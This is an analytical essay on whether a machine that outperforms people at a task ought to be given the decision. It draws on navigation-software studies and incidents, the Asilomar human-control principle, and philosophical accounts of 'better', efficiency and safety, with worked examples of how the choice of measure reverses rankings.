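# What it means for a machine to decide better than a person: efficiency, safety and the case for delegation

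## The argument from better performance to delegation

Automated decision-making is the use of data and software to make a decision in a person's place or to recommend one to that person. Canadian immigration officials have used it since 2014 for parts of their work, some American courts consult software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and trading firms let programs place orders on financial markets. Organisations adopt it to cut costs or to treat like cases alike. Many of these proposals rest on a more general argument, that people should hand a decision over once a machine makes it better than a person does. The strength of this argument depends on what "better" means. Two of the most common meanings are "more efficient" and "safer", and a machine can be one without being the other.

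Choosing a driving route is an everyday case. Navigation software such as Google Maps compares current travel times across a whole road network and picks the fastest route in a moment. Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), all nine of whom worked for Google, estimated what drivers gain from this in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*. They simulated traffic in Salt Lake City on a day in December 2020, first with cars following routes that real drivers had taken, according to phone location records. They then picked some of the cars at random, gave each the fastest route for the traffic at that moment, and ran the simulation again. The re-routed cars saved 6.5% of their travel time on average, and 12.5% where the software's route differed from the driver's own. On a ten-minute trip, those savings are about 40 and 75 seconds.

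Navigation software seems to make fewer mistakes than a driver, but larger ones. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, searched English-language news published since 2010 and found 158 serious incidents in which a navigation device had played a part, with 52 deaths in total. A Canadian couple in rural Nevada chose the "shortest path" option, which took them along a little-maintained road where they were stranded for 49 days; the husband died. Another driver, told at night to turn right where a freeway ramp runs beside a railway line, turned onto the tracks. In just over half of the incidents for which the researchers could identify a technical cause, the map data had missing or incorrect information about the road, most often its surface, its width or the height of a bridge over it.

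A single error in a navigation app can also reach thousands of drivers at once, whereas a driver who wrongly remembers that a road is closed delays one car. In September 2026 Google Maps showed part of the A9, a main road through Perthshire in Scotland, as closed when it was open, and sent traffic down a single-track lane. Clubic's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* describes motorhomes and a large coach on a road with no passing places, from Friday to Monday. One resident needed nearly 45 minutes for a ten-minute drive to her parents' house, and villagers feared that an ambulance could not get through. deCourville (2026) reports in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* that some drivers had to reverse to get out of the jam. Similar false closures had appeared in Germany in May 2025 and March 2026. In the March case, according to Večernji list's *Tisuće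 vozača skrenulo s autoceste zbog jedne pogreške*, many drivers left the open A3 motorway near Wiesbaden in the morning rush hour.

The software decides better than the driver when judged by minutes saved per trip, but the driver may well decide better when judged by the worst outcome one wrong choice can bring. Nobody can tell from these studies which is safer overall. Lin and colleagues did not know what share of all incidents had reached the news, and they warn that newspapers may favour fatal ones. They also had no comparable set of incidents involving drivers who used paper maps.

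### The argument and its conclusion

The common argument would settle the matter in the software's favour:

1. The machine outperforms the person at this task.
2. Whoever performs a task better should decide it.
3. So the machine should decide.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "better" has the same meaning in each.

The conclusion is that people should delegate, which means giving a person or a machine the authority to settle a decision. Advice is weaker because somebody else still has to accept or refuse it. An experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) used a very pure form of delegation. Participants first worked on a logic task. Each then chose whether their own performance or an agent's would determine the payment of a third person, who received extra money if the selected puzzle had been solved correctly. For some participants the agent was another person in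 the session, and for others it was an algorithm. The experimenters programmed the algorithm to do exactly as well as the people in the room, so that nobody could prefer one agent for being more capable. The design assumes that willingness to delegate can vary while performance stays the same.

Navigation software formally only gives advice, because the driver still controls the vehicle, but in practice this differs little from delegation. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, from the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), describes cars and delivery trucks near Herisau that keep ending up on a steep gravel road closed to vehicles, because their drivers follow the instructions and ignore the signs. Mint's *Wrong turn?* recounts how, in February 2026, an Amazon driver in England followed a navigation device onto the Broomway, a tidal path that people can normally cross only on foot and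 with a guide, and had to abandon the van to the rising water. Many such drivers cannot easily question the advice. Where Lin and colleagues could tell whether the driver was local, 78% were not, and someone who does not know the area has little to check an instruction against. Following advice that one cannot judge comes close to delegation, even if nobody decided to delegate. The research team that the SNSF funded wants to return more of the responsibility to drivers.

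### Better in what respect, and than whom

Anyone who asserts the first premise must specify at least four things. The most obvious is the criterion, the respect in which the two decision-makers are compared, stated precisely enough to measure. One criterion is efficiency, the amount of a given result obtained per unit of time, money, labour or energy. Another is safety, the extent to which harm is unlikely, limited in severity and understood well enough to predict.

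Arora and colleagues measured travel time, distance and carbon dioxide emissions. Their simulation contained one type of passenger car, and they excluded as unrealistic any trip longer than 20 minutes or more than twice as long as the quickest route. This cautious choice was meant to avoid overstating the savings, but it also meant that the results could not include a car stuck for three days on a logging road. The study is evidence that the software finds faster routes, but concluding that it chooses better routes requires a further claim.

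The comparison also depends on the human benchmark, the performance against which one compares the machine. The benchmark may be an average person, an expert or the best person available, and that person may be alert, tired, drunk or distracted. Software could easily beat a tourist in a rental car and still lose to a taxi driver with twenty years in the city, though both are human drivers. In the Salt Lake City study, the benchmark was the routes that people with location history switched on had been taking. Some of them may already have been using navigation software, in which case the study was partly comparing the software with itself. The paper notes that this could make the savings look smaller than they are. For the incidents that Lin and colleagues collected, the fair comparison would be with a stranger to the area who had no device and might have got lost in some other way.

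The savings also depend on traffic conditions. Arora and colleagues simulated a day during the Covid-19 pandemic, when traffic was light, and expect larger savings on busier roads, but they did not test this. The number of people using the same software matters too. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) compares emissions in three cities as the share of drivers who follow a navigation service grows. In Milan, services from Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19 to 22% when every driver used them. With Bing Maps and Mapbox, the cut reached about 12% when 60 to 70% of drivers took part, and then shrank. For most services in the three cities, the benefit disappeared somewhere between 60% and 80% adoption. Above that level, each driver may still be getting a good route, but more drivers have been sent the same way.

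Finally, the comparison depends on the period it covers. A single simulated day is very unlikely to contain an error that occurs once in several years. Someone who judged Google Maps by that one weekend in Perthshire would reach the opposite verdict from someone who watched the same roads for the rest of the year, though both would have measured correctly.

### Why no measurement supplies the second premise

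Suppose someone fills all these gaps and shows that the machine does better than these people on this criterion, under these conditions and over this period. The first premise is then a fact, but the second still contains the word "should". To conclude that drivers have a duty, or even a good reason, to follow the faster routes, one has to hold that travel time is what matters in the choice and that it outweighs whatever else is at stake, such as the driver's liking for the coast road or the villagers' use of their own lane. Measurement can establish the time saved, but how many minutes would make up for one stranded family is a question about values that one cannot settle with more data on travel times.

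A defender of the argument might reply that "better" should cover all of this, so that a machine decides better only if it does better with everything weighed together, including the villagers. In this wide sense, the second premise is nearly a truism, but no study of travel times or crash rates could establish the first, since somebody must first decide how much each consideration weighs. In a narrower sense of "better", the first premise can be tested, but there is reason to doubt the second. The argument looks strongest when its defender proves the first premise in the narrow sense and then draws the conclusion in the wide one.

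There is a further difficulty, which arises even where everyone agrees on the criterion. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) sets out a formal model in which a person decides, for each category of case, whether to keep the decision or pass it to a machine. The model scores every arrangement by its loss ℓ, a measure of error, so that lower is better. Let A be the machine with the lowest loss when it decides everything alone, and B the machine with the lowest loss when a person H hands cases over in the best possible way. Then

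ℓ(A) ≤ ℓ(B), but ℓ(H, B) ≤ ℓ(H, A).

Suppose a driver makes half her trips near home, where she loses no time on her own, and half in strange towns, where she loses ten minutes a trip. Device A loses one minute near home and four elsewhere, an average of 2.5. Device B loses six near home and one elsewhere, an average of 3.5, so A does better when the devices are tested alone. But if she uses a device only in strange towns, she loses an average of two minutes per trip with A and half a minute with B. In the model, B's advantage can be arbitrarily large, but it depends on her delegating the right trips. If she followed the device everywhere, as the drivers near Herisau seem to do, A would serve her better. So she cannot tell from a stand-alone test alone which device to delegate to, let alone whether to delegate every trip.

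### The Asilomar principle on human control

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) ran into these problems when they tried to write a rule about delegation. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Principles*, a list of 23 principles named after Asilomar in California. The sixteenth, titled Human Control, is that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in pursuit of objectives that humans have chosen. A 2023 California resolution reprints the list, according to the text on LegiScan. The principle leaves this choice to humans but doesn't mention performance or include any test for deciding when to delegate.

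Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, asked several researchers what the principle would require. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, doubted that anyone could break it, since people build AI systems and so in some sense delegate to them every decision they make. He thought the practical question was which decisions people consciously delegate. Someone who controls a walking robot is content to let it choose where each foot lands, as long as it obeys higher-level commands. Open-ended tasks are harder to delegate. An employer who asks an employee to solve a problem does not add that the employee must not break the law or spend all the company's money, because both of them take this for granted. Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?", because nobody can take such limits for granted with a machine.

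The view that a machine should make decisions if it makes them well came from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville. He thought people had already given up control in fields such as stock trading and running power grids, where events move too fast for them to follow, and that this was acceptable as long as the machines made good decisions. By good decisions he meant those we would make if we had enough intelligence, data and time. No person can supply that benchmark, so nobody can compare a machine's decisions with it directly. Yampolskiy acknowledged this difficulty, saying that we would want to step in only where the machine's decisions diverge from ours, and that finding those cases is the unsolved problem of value alignment. Value alignment means getting a machine to pursue what people actually want.

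John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, wanted people to stay involved until it was shown that leaving them out would be beneficial "more often than not". This standard is easier to check, but it is too weak. Navigation software could meet it and still occasionally send a car onto a railway line, because the standard counts bad outcomes without weighing their severity. Havens also cited research finding that when a system works 99% of the time, the people supervising it stop paying attention and then struggle to take over when it fails. He called this the most dangerous situation. It suggests that we can't always let the machine decide and rely on a person in reserve.

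Two philosophers raised different doubts. Patrick Lin, of California Polytechnic State University, did not think people must have meaningful control over everything, but he warned that without it nobody may know who is responsible when something goes wrong. Better performance does not remove that worry, since even a very good decision-maker sometimes fails. Susan Schneider, then at the University of Connecticut, did not see how people could trust a system vastly more intelligent than they are, because the usual methods of verification seem to stop working. If she is right, the first premise is hardest to check in the cases where its defenders will be most confident of it.

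One of Conn's examples is a car that chooses its passenger's destination. The car may correctly infer that the passenger wants to eat, and may pick a restaurant with better reviews than the one the passenger had in mind. Conn suggests that most people have a specific place they want to go and may not want the car to choose. It is hard to say what would count as a mistake here. The philosopher James Moor used the term "fuzzy standards" for decisions like this, which people often cannot mark correct or incorrect. A passenger can object to the car's choice without claiming to know more about restaurants.

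### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this argument. Analysis of the words "efficient" and "safe" shows what a claim of better performance implies, and formal reasoning shows when a change of measure reverses the ranking of machine and person. Controlled experiments and the records of systems in use, from bail decisions and cancer screening to software agents and driverless cars, test the first premise, each with its own criterion and human benchmark. The second premise is a matter for philosophical argument. Surveys and legal tests show what people and legislators require before they will accept a machine's decision. This is evidence of their values, but it does not settle whether they are right to hold them.

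## What "better", "efficient" and "safe" mean

### Better at, better for and better that

"Good" has no definite meaning until one knows which noun it describes. Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, showed this with the example of a distant car. If one person sees that the object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by combining "it is good" with "it is a car" in the same way. Geach called adjectives like "good" attributive and included "big" among them, since a big flea is not a big animal.

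"Good" can still have a definite meaning. Geach compared it to the phrase "the square of", which stands for no number by itself but gives exactly one answer when given a number. With "good", we often have to supply the thing's purpose. A person who does not know that hygrometers measure humidity cannot know what a good hygrometer is. Decisions have purposes too, and people disagree about them. One school may choose pupils for their exam results while another tries to keep siblings together. A program that picked the strongest candidates would be good at admissions for the first school and bad at them for the second.

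The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson developed this idea in an article, *The Right and the Good* (1997), and a book, *Normativity* (2008). She argued that nothing is simply good, only good in some respect, such as good at crosswords, good for a sore throat or good to look at. Critics reply that people do use "good" and "bad" on their own. Someone may think a nuclear missile is a terrible thing while admitting that it works perfectly as a missile. Who is right makes little difference to the argument about delegation. On Thomson's view, "the machine is better" is incomplete until someone says in what respect. Her critics' view also allows it to mean better overall, taking account of everything at stake, but no test of one skill can establish that.

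The argument for delegation shifts between three claims: that a machine is better at a task, that somebody is better off if the machine does it, and that it is better that the machine decides. A chess program is better at chess than a ten-year-old at a club tournament, but she would not be better off playing its moves, because she would learn nothing. It would also not be better that the program decided, because she would be cheating. Geach similarly observed that a chess move is something a human being does, but a good chess move need not be a good thing for a human being to do.

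Even a machine that is better at a task and better for the person concerned may have no claim to decide. Suppose a program would invest a retired woman's savings more profitably than she does, and the extra money would improve her life. The program's owner would still need her consent to move the money. It can also be better to leave a decision to something with no skill at all. Football referees toss a coin to settle which team picks an end, and both teams accept this because neither can influence the result.

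Geach's account gives some support to delegation. He held that anyone who wants a thing of some kind will, normally and other things being equal, choose one they think good over one they think bad. A driver who wants only the fastest route therefore has a reason to let the better route-finder choose. But Geach meant the qualification seriously, and he also thought that calling something good of its kind need not recommend it to anyone. For example, calling a man a good burglar does not praise him, and would guide the choice only of someone who wanted a burglar, such as a commando leader picking people for a special job.

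### Efficiency as a ratio

The definition of efficiency can be written as a ratio:

efficiency = result / resource used.

To compare the efficiency of two decision-makers, we have to measure the same result and the same resource for each. Suppose a town office has 100 applications for parking permits. A clerk paid £20 an hour answers them in 10 hours, which costs £200. A program answers them in five minutes for £10. If the result we measure is an answered application, the program is far more efficient in both time and money.

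Now suppose that the clerk gets 3 answers wrong and the program 15, and that correcting each one takes a clerk two hours. If the result is defined as a correctly answered application, the clerk's batch takes 16 hours and costs £320, while the program's takes just over 30 hours and costs £610. The work is the same as before, but the ranking has changed because the result is defined differently.

The office could also leave the corrections to the applicants, who would spend their own afternoons filling in appeal forms. The program would then look cheaper again in the office's accounts, because the office doesn't pay for that time. Efficiency claims often leave out the time other people lose. A study of the time navigation software saves its users would not normally include the Perthshire resident who needed 45 minutes to reach her parents, unless she also used the software.

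People rarely count energy when they compare a machine with a person. In *Can machines think efficiently?*, Winchell (2025) proposes adding it to the Turing test, in which an interrogator questions hidden players and tries to tell which is the machine. In his version, the interrogator also sees how much energy each answer took. One of his examples is adding 34,957 to 70,764. A calculator gives 105,721 almost at once, and a person takes about 30 seconds. A large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) passes the sum to a calculating program and gives the same answer faster than the person. But Winchell sees no reason to use a language model for this, because its output can vary and it uses more energy than a calculator, which always gives the right sum.

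Winchell did not measure any of this. His test needs a device that measures human and machine thinking in the same unit, and he says no such device exists. Even with one, somebody would have to decide when to start counting. He points out that the energy used to produce an answer includes the energy used to maintain the knowledge behind it. This might include years of school meals for a person, and for a language model, the energy used in training, spread over all the questions people eventually ask it. Either could turn out to be more efficient, depending on how one divides up this energy.

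A ranking by efficiency also applies only to a particular set of tasks. Winchell notes that with a finite list of questions and a fixed budget for each player, one can run every player, record the results and rank them. If the list is infinite and the budget unlimited, no general procedure can establish whether one computing machine beats another on every question. No test could therefore confirm that a machine is "more efficient than a person" unless the tasks are specified.

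The ratio also leaves out whether the result is worth having, and efficiency is good only when it is. Householders buy locks to make burglars less efficient: a lock rarely makes a burglary impossible, but it does make it slower and noisier. Similarly, a program that writes ten thousand fraudulent letters for the price of one is worse than a slow human fraudster because it is more efficient.

### Severity, probability and what nobody knows

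*Safety is more than the antonym of risk* (Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson, 2006) distinguishes an absolute and a relative sense of "safe". In the absolute sense, something is safe only if it carries no risk. Hardly any machine or person could meet this standard, so arguments about delegation almost always use the relative sense, in which something is safe if its risk is low enough. Showing that a machine is safer than a person does not show that its risk is low enough for a given purpose. For example, a machine that drives more safely than a drunk person may still be too dangerous to use on public roads.

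The usual measure of risk combines a harm's severity and probability. Civil aviation officially defines safety in relative terms, as a state in which people have reduced the risks of flying to an acceptable level and keep them there. Training slides from Transportstyrelsen, Sweden's transport agency, reproduce this definition. They score probability and severity from 1 to 3 and multiply the two, so a likely but minor event (3 × 1) gets the same score as an unlikely but very severe one (1 × 3).

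Risk analysts do the same multiplication with finer numbers. If the possible harms have severities s₁, s₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

According to Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), all the main forms of technological risk analysis use one model of this type, in which both the probabilities and the values are assumed to be objective. Over many independent repetitions, the average harm comes close to the expected harm, so someone who keeps choosing the option with the lower expected harm should cause less harm in the long run. This argument for the model is weaker for a decision that people make only once, or for many decisions that can all fail together.

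Something can also be an acceptable risk without being safe, although the aviation definition treats the two as the same. People who escaped from slavery in the American South risked terrible punishment and death. The risk was worth taking, but the journey was not safe. A larger potential gain can make a risk more acceptable, but it doesn't make the activity safer. So a company can show that the benefits of its machine outweigh the dangers without showing that the machine is safe.

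Möller, Hansson and Peterson mainly argue that safety also depends on how well anyone knows the probability and severity of harm. Suppose that two automatic train brakes have never failed, one in 3,000 stops and the other in 3 million. Under a standard statistical rule, after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The less-tested brake might therefore fail once in 1,000 stops, while the other is very unlikely to fail more than once in a million. A railway that chose the less-tested brake for its safety would be guessing, despite that brake's perfect record.

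Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, concludes from this kind of uncertainty that a strictly objective concept of safety is impossible to achieve. Every risk figure for a complex system is somebody's estimate, and he proposes that the best available substitute for an objective concept is a judgement that different informed people can share. When people compare a machine with a human decision-maker, they may know a great deal about how humans fail at the task, from decades of experience, and very little about how the machine fails. In that case, the machine and the person would not be equally safe even if the estimates of expected harm were equal.

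Engineers already guard against more than the risks they can calculate. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load that anyone expects on it. This margin is needed partly because loads and materials vary, and engineers can often describe that variation with probabilities. But *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists other reasons, including designers' mistakes and types of failure that nobody has thought of. A calculation can hardly include the chance that it is itself wrong. *Safety and decision-making* (2006), a thesis by Möller, argues that we can't fully explain such practices if safety means only reducing risk, and that it must also include reducing uncertainty.

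### Patterns of loss

A definition of safety also has to specify which harms count. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces how industry standards have come to cover more of them. ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles in general, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where the harm is physical injury to people caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 adds injuries that happen although everything works as designed, for instance because a sensor's range is too short. UL 4600, written for driverless vehicles, adds damage to property, animals and the environment, and considers the vehicle's total risk as well as each hazard separately.

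Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, think that even this is too narrow, and much of their evidence comes from driverless taxis in San Francisco. When one of these cars can't handle a situation, it may stop where it is, which lowers the risk of a crash but can block a fire engine. The fire department eventually reported 74 cases of interference with its work. Nobody definitively showed that any of them had injured a person, so they would hardly count under a definition limited to injuries.

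Their new definition of risk replaces a single harmful event with "a loss, or pattern of losses", and replaces severity with how much the consequences matter to the people affected. A loss can be any adverse outcome, including a burden on society. A pattern of losses can matter more than the same losses taken separately. A line of robotaxis once stopped together, reportedly because a concert had overloaded the mobile phone network. One stranded car is a nuisance, but if an earthquake stranded hundreds, ambulances might not get through. The robotaxi stoppage and the false road closure in Perthshire were both what engineers call common-cause failures, in which one fault makes many decisions go wrong together.

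The pattern can also lie in who bears the losses. Koopman and Widen point out that 11 of the 74 cases happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and very poor district. The Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency services, so a robotaxi there will meet more fire engines however it drives, which weakens the evidence. But the example still shows that the old definitions leave out this kind of pattern, because someone assessing each incident separately would have no reason to notice where the others had happened.

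Koopman and Widen then define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, with low total risk as only one of them. The constraints may come from law or ethics as well as from estimates of harm. This definition covers much of what people complain about when they call a vehicle unsafe. But if equal treatment and obedience to traffic law are part of safety, nobody can say that a car is safe but unfair, or that breaking a rule made it safer, and a city deciding whether to license the cars may need to say either. The people affected may also disagree about how important a loss is, and the definition does not settle whose view should prevail. It seems better to adopt the wider range of losses, including patterns, and to keep fairness and legality as separate criteria.

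### Whether safety is a kind of efficiency

One could argue that safety is only efficiency at avoiding harm, so the safest policy is the one that avoids the most harm for the resources used, usually money. This is a serious position, because a health service with a fixed budget that buys an expensive protection for ten people may be giving up a cheap one that would have saved a hundred.

But efficiency is the amount of harm avoided for the money spent, while safety depends on how much harm remains. Suppose smoke alarms would prevent four deaths in a city's tower blocks for £1 million, and sprinklers would prevent six for £10 million. The alarms would avoid nearly seven times as much harm per pound, but the sprinklers would make the blocks safer. Someone defending the claim can respond by giving up the definition and saying only that we should want safety measures to be efficient at avoiding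 harm.

An example from Hansson tests this weaker claim. A shipbuilder designs an unsinkable ship, and a risk analysis confirms that it is extremely unlikely to sink. Lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, and the same money would save many more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. The *Titanic*'s hull had sixteen watertight compartments, and four could flood safely. The ship had lifeboats for only about half of those on board because people believed it could not sink.

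A defender of efficiency can answer that the analyst should include the chance of a mistake. Suppose the lifeboats cost $1.5 million and would save 1,500 people if the ship sank, and the analysis puts the chance of sinking at one in a million. The cost per expected life saved is then $1,000 million. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand, the cost falls to about $91 million. With a 10% chance of such an error, it falls to about $10 million, which some governments might consider paying. The verdict depends almost entirely on how far one trusts the analysis. The formula can therefore include Hansson's worry, but someone has to judge the chance of error, because there are no data from which to calculate it. His own advice also has a gap, since the possibility of an unknown error would justify a second set of lifeboats and a third.

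Koopman and Widen raise a different objection with a hypothetical driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people had been dying each year, 20 of them pedestrians, the total would fall to 50, 40 of them pedestrians. This is a risk transfer, because total harm falls while harm to an identifiable group rises. The system is a great success if measured by harm avoided, but a pedestrian could correctly say that the roads had become twice as dangerous for her. Whether fairness is part of the meaning of "safe" is open to dispute. Either way, the system is safer only for people in cars, and anyone who calls it safer overall has chosen to add the two groups' deaths together.

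Rights give a further reason not to pursue the lowest total harm by every means. Police who locked a mountaineer in his hotel room would make him safer but would still wrong him, because the risk was his to take. One driving system rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, which led to a safety recall in the United States. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that this prevents rear-end collisions and lowers total harm, and they expect that people would still object to a machine that breaks the law by design. A defender might reply that this objection is not about safety, and that seems right, since the mountaineer really is safer in his room. Unlike uncertainty, which affects whether people have achieved safety, rights limit what they may do to achieve it.

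### Other ways in which a decision can be better

A machine can be efficient and safe and still decide worse in some other respect, such as accuracy or consistency, which are different from each other. An examiner who fails every essay with a spelling mistake in its opening line is consistent but often wrong. Another examiner gives an essay 62 on Monday and 68 on Friday when it deserves 65. Her marks are right on average, but a student's result depends on the day she marks the essay.

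Neither accuracy nor consistency guarantees equal treatment. Suppose a bank's program judges 10,000 loan applications and gets 95% of them right. It could still be right for 97% of the 9,000 applicants born in the country and only 77% of the 1,000 born elsewhere. A fire service that required every applicant to be at least 180 centimetres tall would apply one rule consistently but turn away nearly all women.

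Giving reasons is also separate from deciding correctly. A council may be right to refuse a permit for a garage, but if its letter contains only the word "refused", the applicant cannot tell whether the council misread her drawings, or whether she should move the garage or abandon the plan. An official or a language model can also produce fluent reasons for a bad decision, so reasons don't prove that a decision is accurate.

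Giving reasons for a decision is different from being answerable for it, though people sometimes confuse the two. A decision is answerable if somebody has to defend it, can change it and will bear the consequences if it was wrong. A football referee gives almost no reasons during a match, but the league can review his decisions and suspend him. A letting agency's program might send every rejected tenant a full page of reasons even though nobody at the agency can reverse its decisions.

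In some activities, who does the task is part of what people want from it. Winchell discusses therapy from a machine. He accepts that it may well be the most energy-efficient choice, but thinks that people will always want contact with another human being and that no energy saving can replace it. He does not try to measure the value of this contact, and some people may not want it. For those who do, a machine that matched a therapist in every other respect would still lack something they want.

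No single unit covers all these criteria, so combining them into one score requires deciding how much of one is worth a given amount of another.

### When efficiency and safety compete

Many people assume that a faster decision must be a less careful one. The best-known statement of this idea comes from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel (2013) argues that people and organisations constantly make an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO), because their time and effort are limited and whatever they spend preparing an activity can't be spent carrying it out. They prepare less when output matters most, and more when safety or quality matters most. They can never maximise both efficiency and thoroughness at once, and an activity with too little of either will fail.

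Hollnagel does not regard this as a fault in people. A mechanic who skips a check that has never found anything usually finishes sooner and does no harm. Occasionally the same habit leads to an accident, hence his subtitle, "Why Things That Go Right Sometimes Go Wrong". He thinks machines make the trade-off only if somebody has built it into them, and then by a fixed procedure rather than a rule of thumb. A program will not start skipping checks because it is tired, as a clerk may. But a clerk may also slow down when a case looks odd, and a program will do that only if it was designed to.

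The principle is about thoroughness, which doesn't always improve safety. Extra preparation makes an activity safer only if it catches something harmful. A form that includes the same question four times is thorough but protects nobody. In other tasks, delay is itself dangerous. An ambulance dispatcher who takes ten minutes to choose the ideal crew may lose the patient, and an automatic brake protects people largely because it is quick.

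The quality of the present procedure also matters. Protocolized's *One tension to rule them all* observes that new processes and technologies are rarely either efficient or thorough, so people can often improve both. More of one requires less of the other only at a frontier, where every easy improvement has been made. Research on robots gives some support to this. *Safety-Aware Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis on how robots plan and monitor their movements, calls efficiency and safety competing qualities but reports methods that achieve both in safety-critical situations. This is the thesis's own account of its results, but it is enough to show that efficiency and safety do not conflict by definition.

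Users can also change the relation between safety and efficiency. Hansson mentions evidence that people whose cars had better brakes drove faster or braked later. The brakes made the cars safer at any given speed, and the drivers used some of that safety to save time. Testing the brakes on a closed track would not reveal this effect, because it depends on how people drive once they trust the brakes.

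Whether efficiency and safety compete therefore has to be tested for each task, by running it at different speeds and recording the harm at each. The answer can also depend on which options are compared. Suppose inspectors examine 40 photographs of railway track an hour and miss 5 in every 100 cracks, while a program examines 4,000 photographs an hour and misses 4 in every 100 cracks. The program is both faster and safer. If it examined each photograph three times under different settings, it might miss only 2 in every 100 cracks, but examine only about 1,300 photographs an hour. The railway would gain both speed and safety by replacing the inspectors, but would still have to choose between the two when setting up the program.

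## How the choice of measure can reverse the ranking

### One office and two decision-makers

Even when everyone agrees on the facts, the choice of measure can determine whether a machine or a person comes out ahead. In an invented example, a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year. A person takes 5 minutes per claim and makes 200 errors a year, each of which leaves one household without its payment for a week and counts as one unit of harm. A machine takes 3 seconds per claim and makes 80 such errors a year. But each year there is also a 1% chance that a faulty update makes the machine cancel the payments of 5,000 households, which the office needs four weeks to restore. This common-cause failure does 20,000 units of harm.

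The person spends 50,000 minutes a year on the claims, or 833 hours, and the machine spends 8.3 hours. The person's expected harm is 200 units, while the machine's is

80 + 0.01 × 20,000 = 280.

| Measure, per year | Person | Machine | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 833 | 8.3 | Machine |
| Harm in a year without the failure | 200 | 80 | Machine |
| Expected harm | 200 | 280 | Person |
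| Harm in a year with the failure | 200 | 20,080 | Person |

The machine does less harm in 99 years out of 100 but more harm on average. It spares households 120 units in an ordinary year, so it would need about 167 ordinary years to make up for one failure, but at a 1% yearly chance, a failure happens about once every 100 years. The two do equal harm on average when 80 + 20,000p = 200, where p is the yearly chance of the failure, which gives p = 0.6%.

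A machine with the same expected harm but no common-cause failure would be much easier to judge. If it made 280 separate errors in an average year, the yearly total would nearly always fall between about 247 and 313, and the office would soon see that the person did better. A machine with the rare failure has a 90% chance of going ten years without one. It would then have caused 800 units of harm against the person's 2,000, and anyone who relied on that record would choose the machine. Tail risk is hard to manage partly because the record usually looks this good until the failure happens.

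In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe how a defective software update to automated vehicles could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it. They warn that such events could invalidate forecasts that treat failures as random and independent. Using the same software in every car lets a company improve the whole fleet at once, but it also means that one fault can affect every car.

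### Five rules for choosing

The least controversial rule, dominance, is to choose an option if it is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. It requires no view about how much speed or safety matters. It gives no answer when the criteria are hours and expected harm, because the machine is faster and the person does less expected harm. But an office that measured harm by the number of ordinary errors would find that the machine dominates, with 8.3 hours against 833 and 80 errors against 200. Dominance assumes that the list of criteria is complete and that each is measured in the right way, so it can give a clear but wrong answer when someone leaves the rare failure off the list.

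A weighted sum can rank the two, but it requires an exchange rate between hours and harm. If an hour of work is worth w units of harm, the person's total is 200 + 833w and the machine's is 280 + 8.3w. The machine saves 825 hours and adds 80 units of harm, so its total is lower only if w is more than 80/825, or about 0.097. To choose the machine on this basis, the office must accept one more household going without money for a week for about every ten hours of staff time saved.

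Whether that is callous depends on what happens to the saved hours. If staff spent them visiting people who had not claimed what they were owed, and each hour prevented more than 0.097 units of harm, the machine would reduce total harm even at a 1% chance of failure. The exchange rate between hours and harm would then be partly a matter of fact. If the office cut its budget instead, somebody would have to compare money with hardship directly. Either way, the weighted sum adds harms together, so it counts 5,000 households losing a month's income at once as exactly as bad as the same losses spread over a century. Losses that come together may be worse, because a food bank that can help only fifty families a week could not help thousands at once.

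With a safety threshold, the office doesn't have to put a value on every hour. It sets a limit on expected harm, rejects any option above it, and picks the fastest of the rest. If the limit is 200 units, the person's own level, the office rejects the machine. If the limit is 300, both pass and the office picks the machine because it is faster. Medical researchers use a similar limit when they test whether a new treatment is no more than a set amount worse than the old one. The constraints that Koopman and Widen set for driverless cars work in the same way, since a good score on one cannot make up for failing another. But a threshold ignores differences in harm between options on the same side of it. With a limit of 300, the office would pick a machine with 299 units of expected harm over one with 81 if the first were a second faster.

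One could instead give safety absolute priority, so that the option with lower expected harm always ranks first and speed only breaks ties. The person then ranks first, and would still do so if the machine's expected harm were 201. This rule assumes that no time saving could justify even the smallest increase in harm. It also relies heavily on accurate estimates. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) makes the same objection to always preferring the theory that best fits the data, because data contain random noise and a slightly better fit may mean nothing. In the office, a difference of one unit in estimated harm could easily be noise, but under this rule it would outweigh 825 hours.

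Finally, the office could judge by the worst year instead of the average. It would then compare 20,080 units for the machine with 200 for the person, and choose the person. It would do so even if the machine's failure had a one-in-a-billion chance, which makes the rule hard to use in practice, since almost any choice could conceivably lead to disaster. The comparison also assumes that the person never causes a disaster, but a real clerk might misread a new regulation and refuse every claim from widowers for six months.

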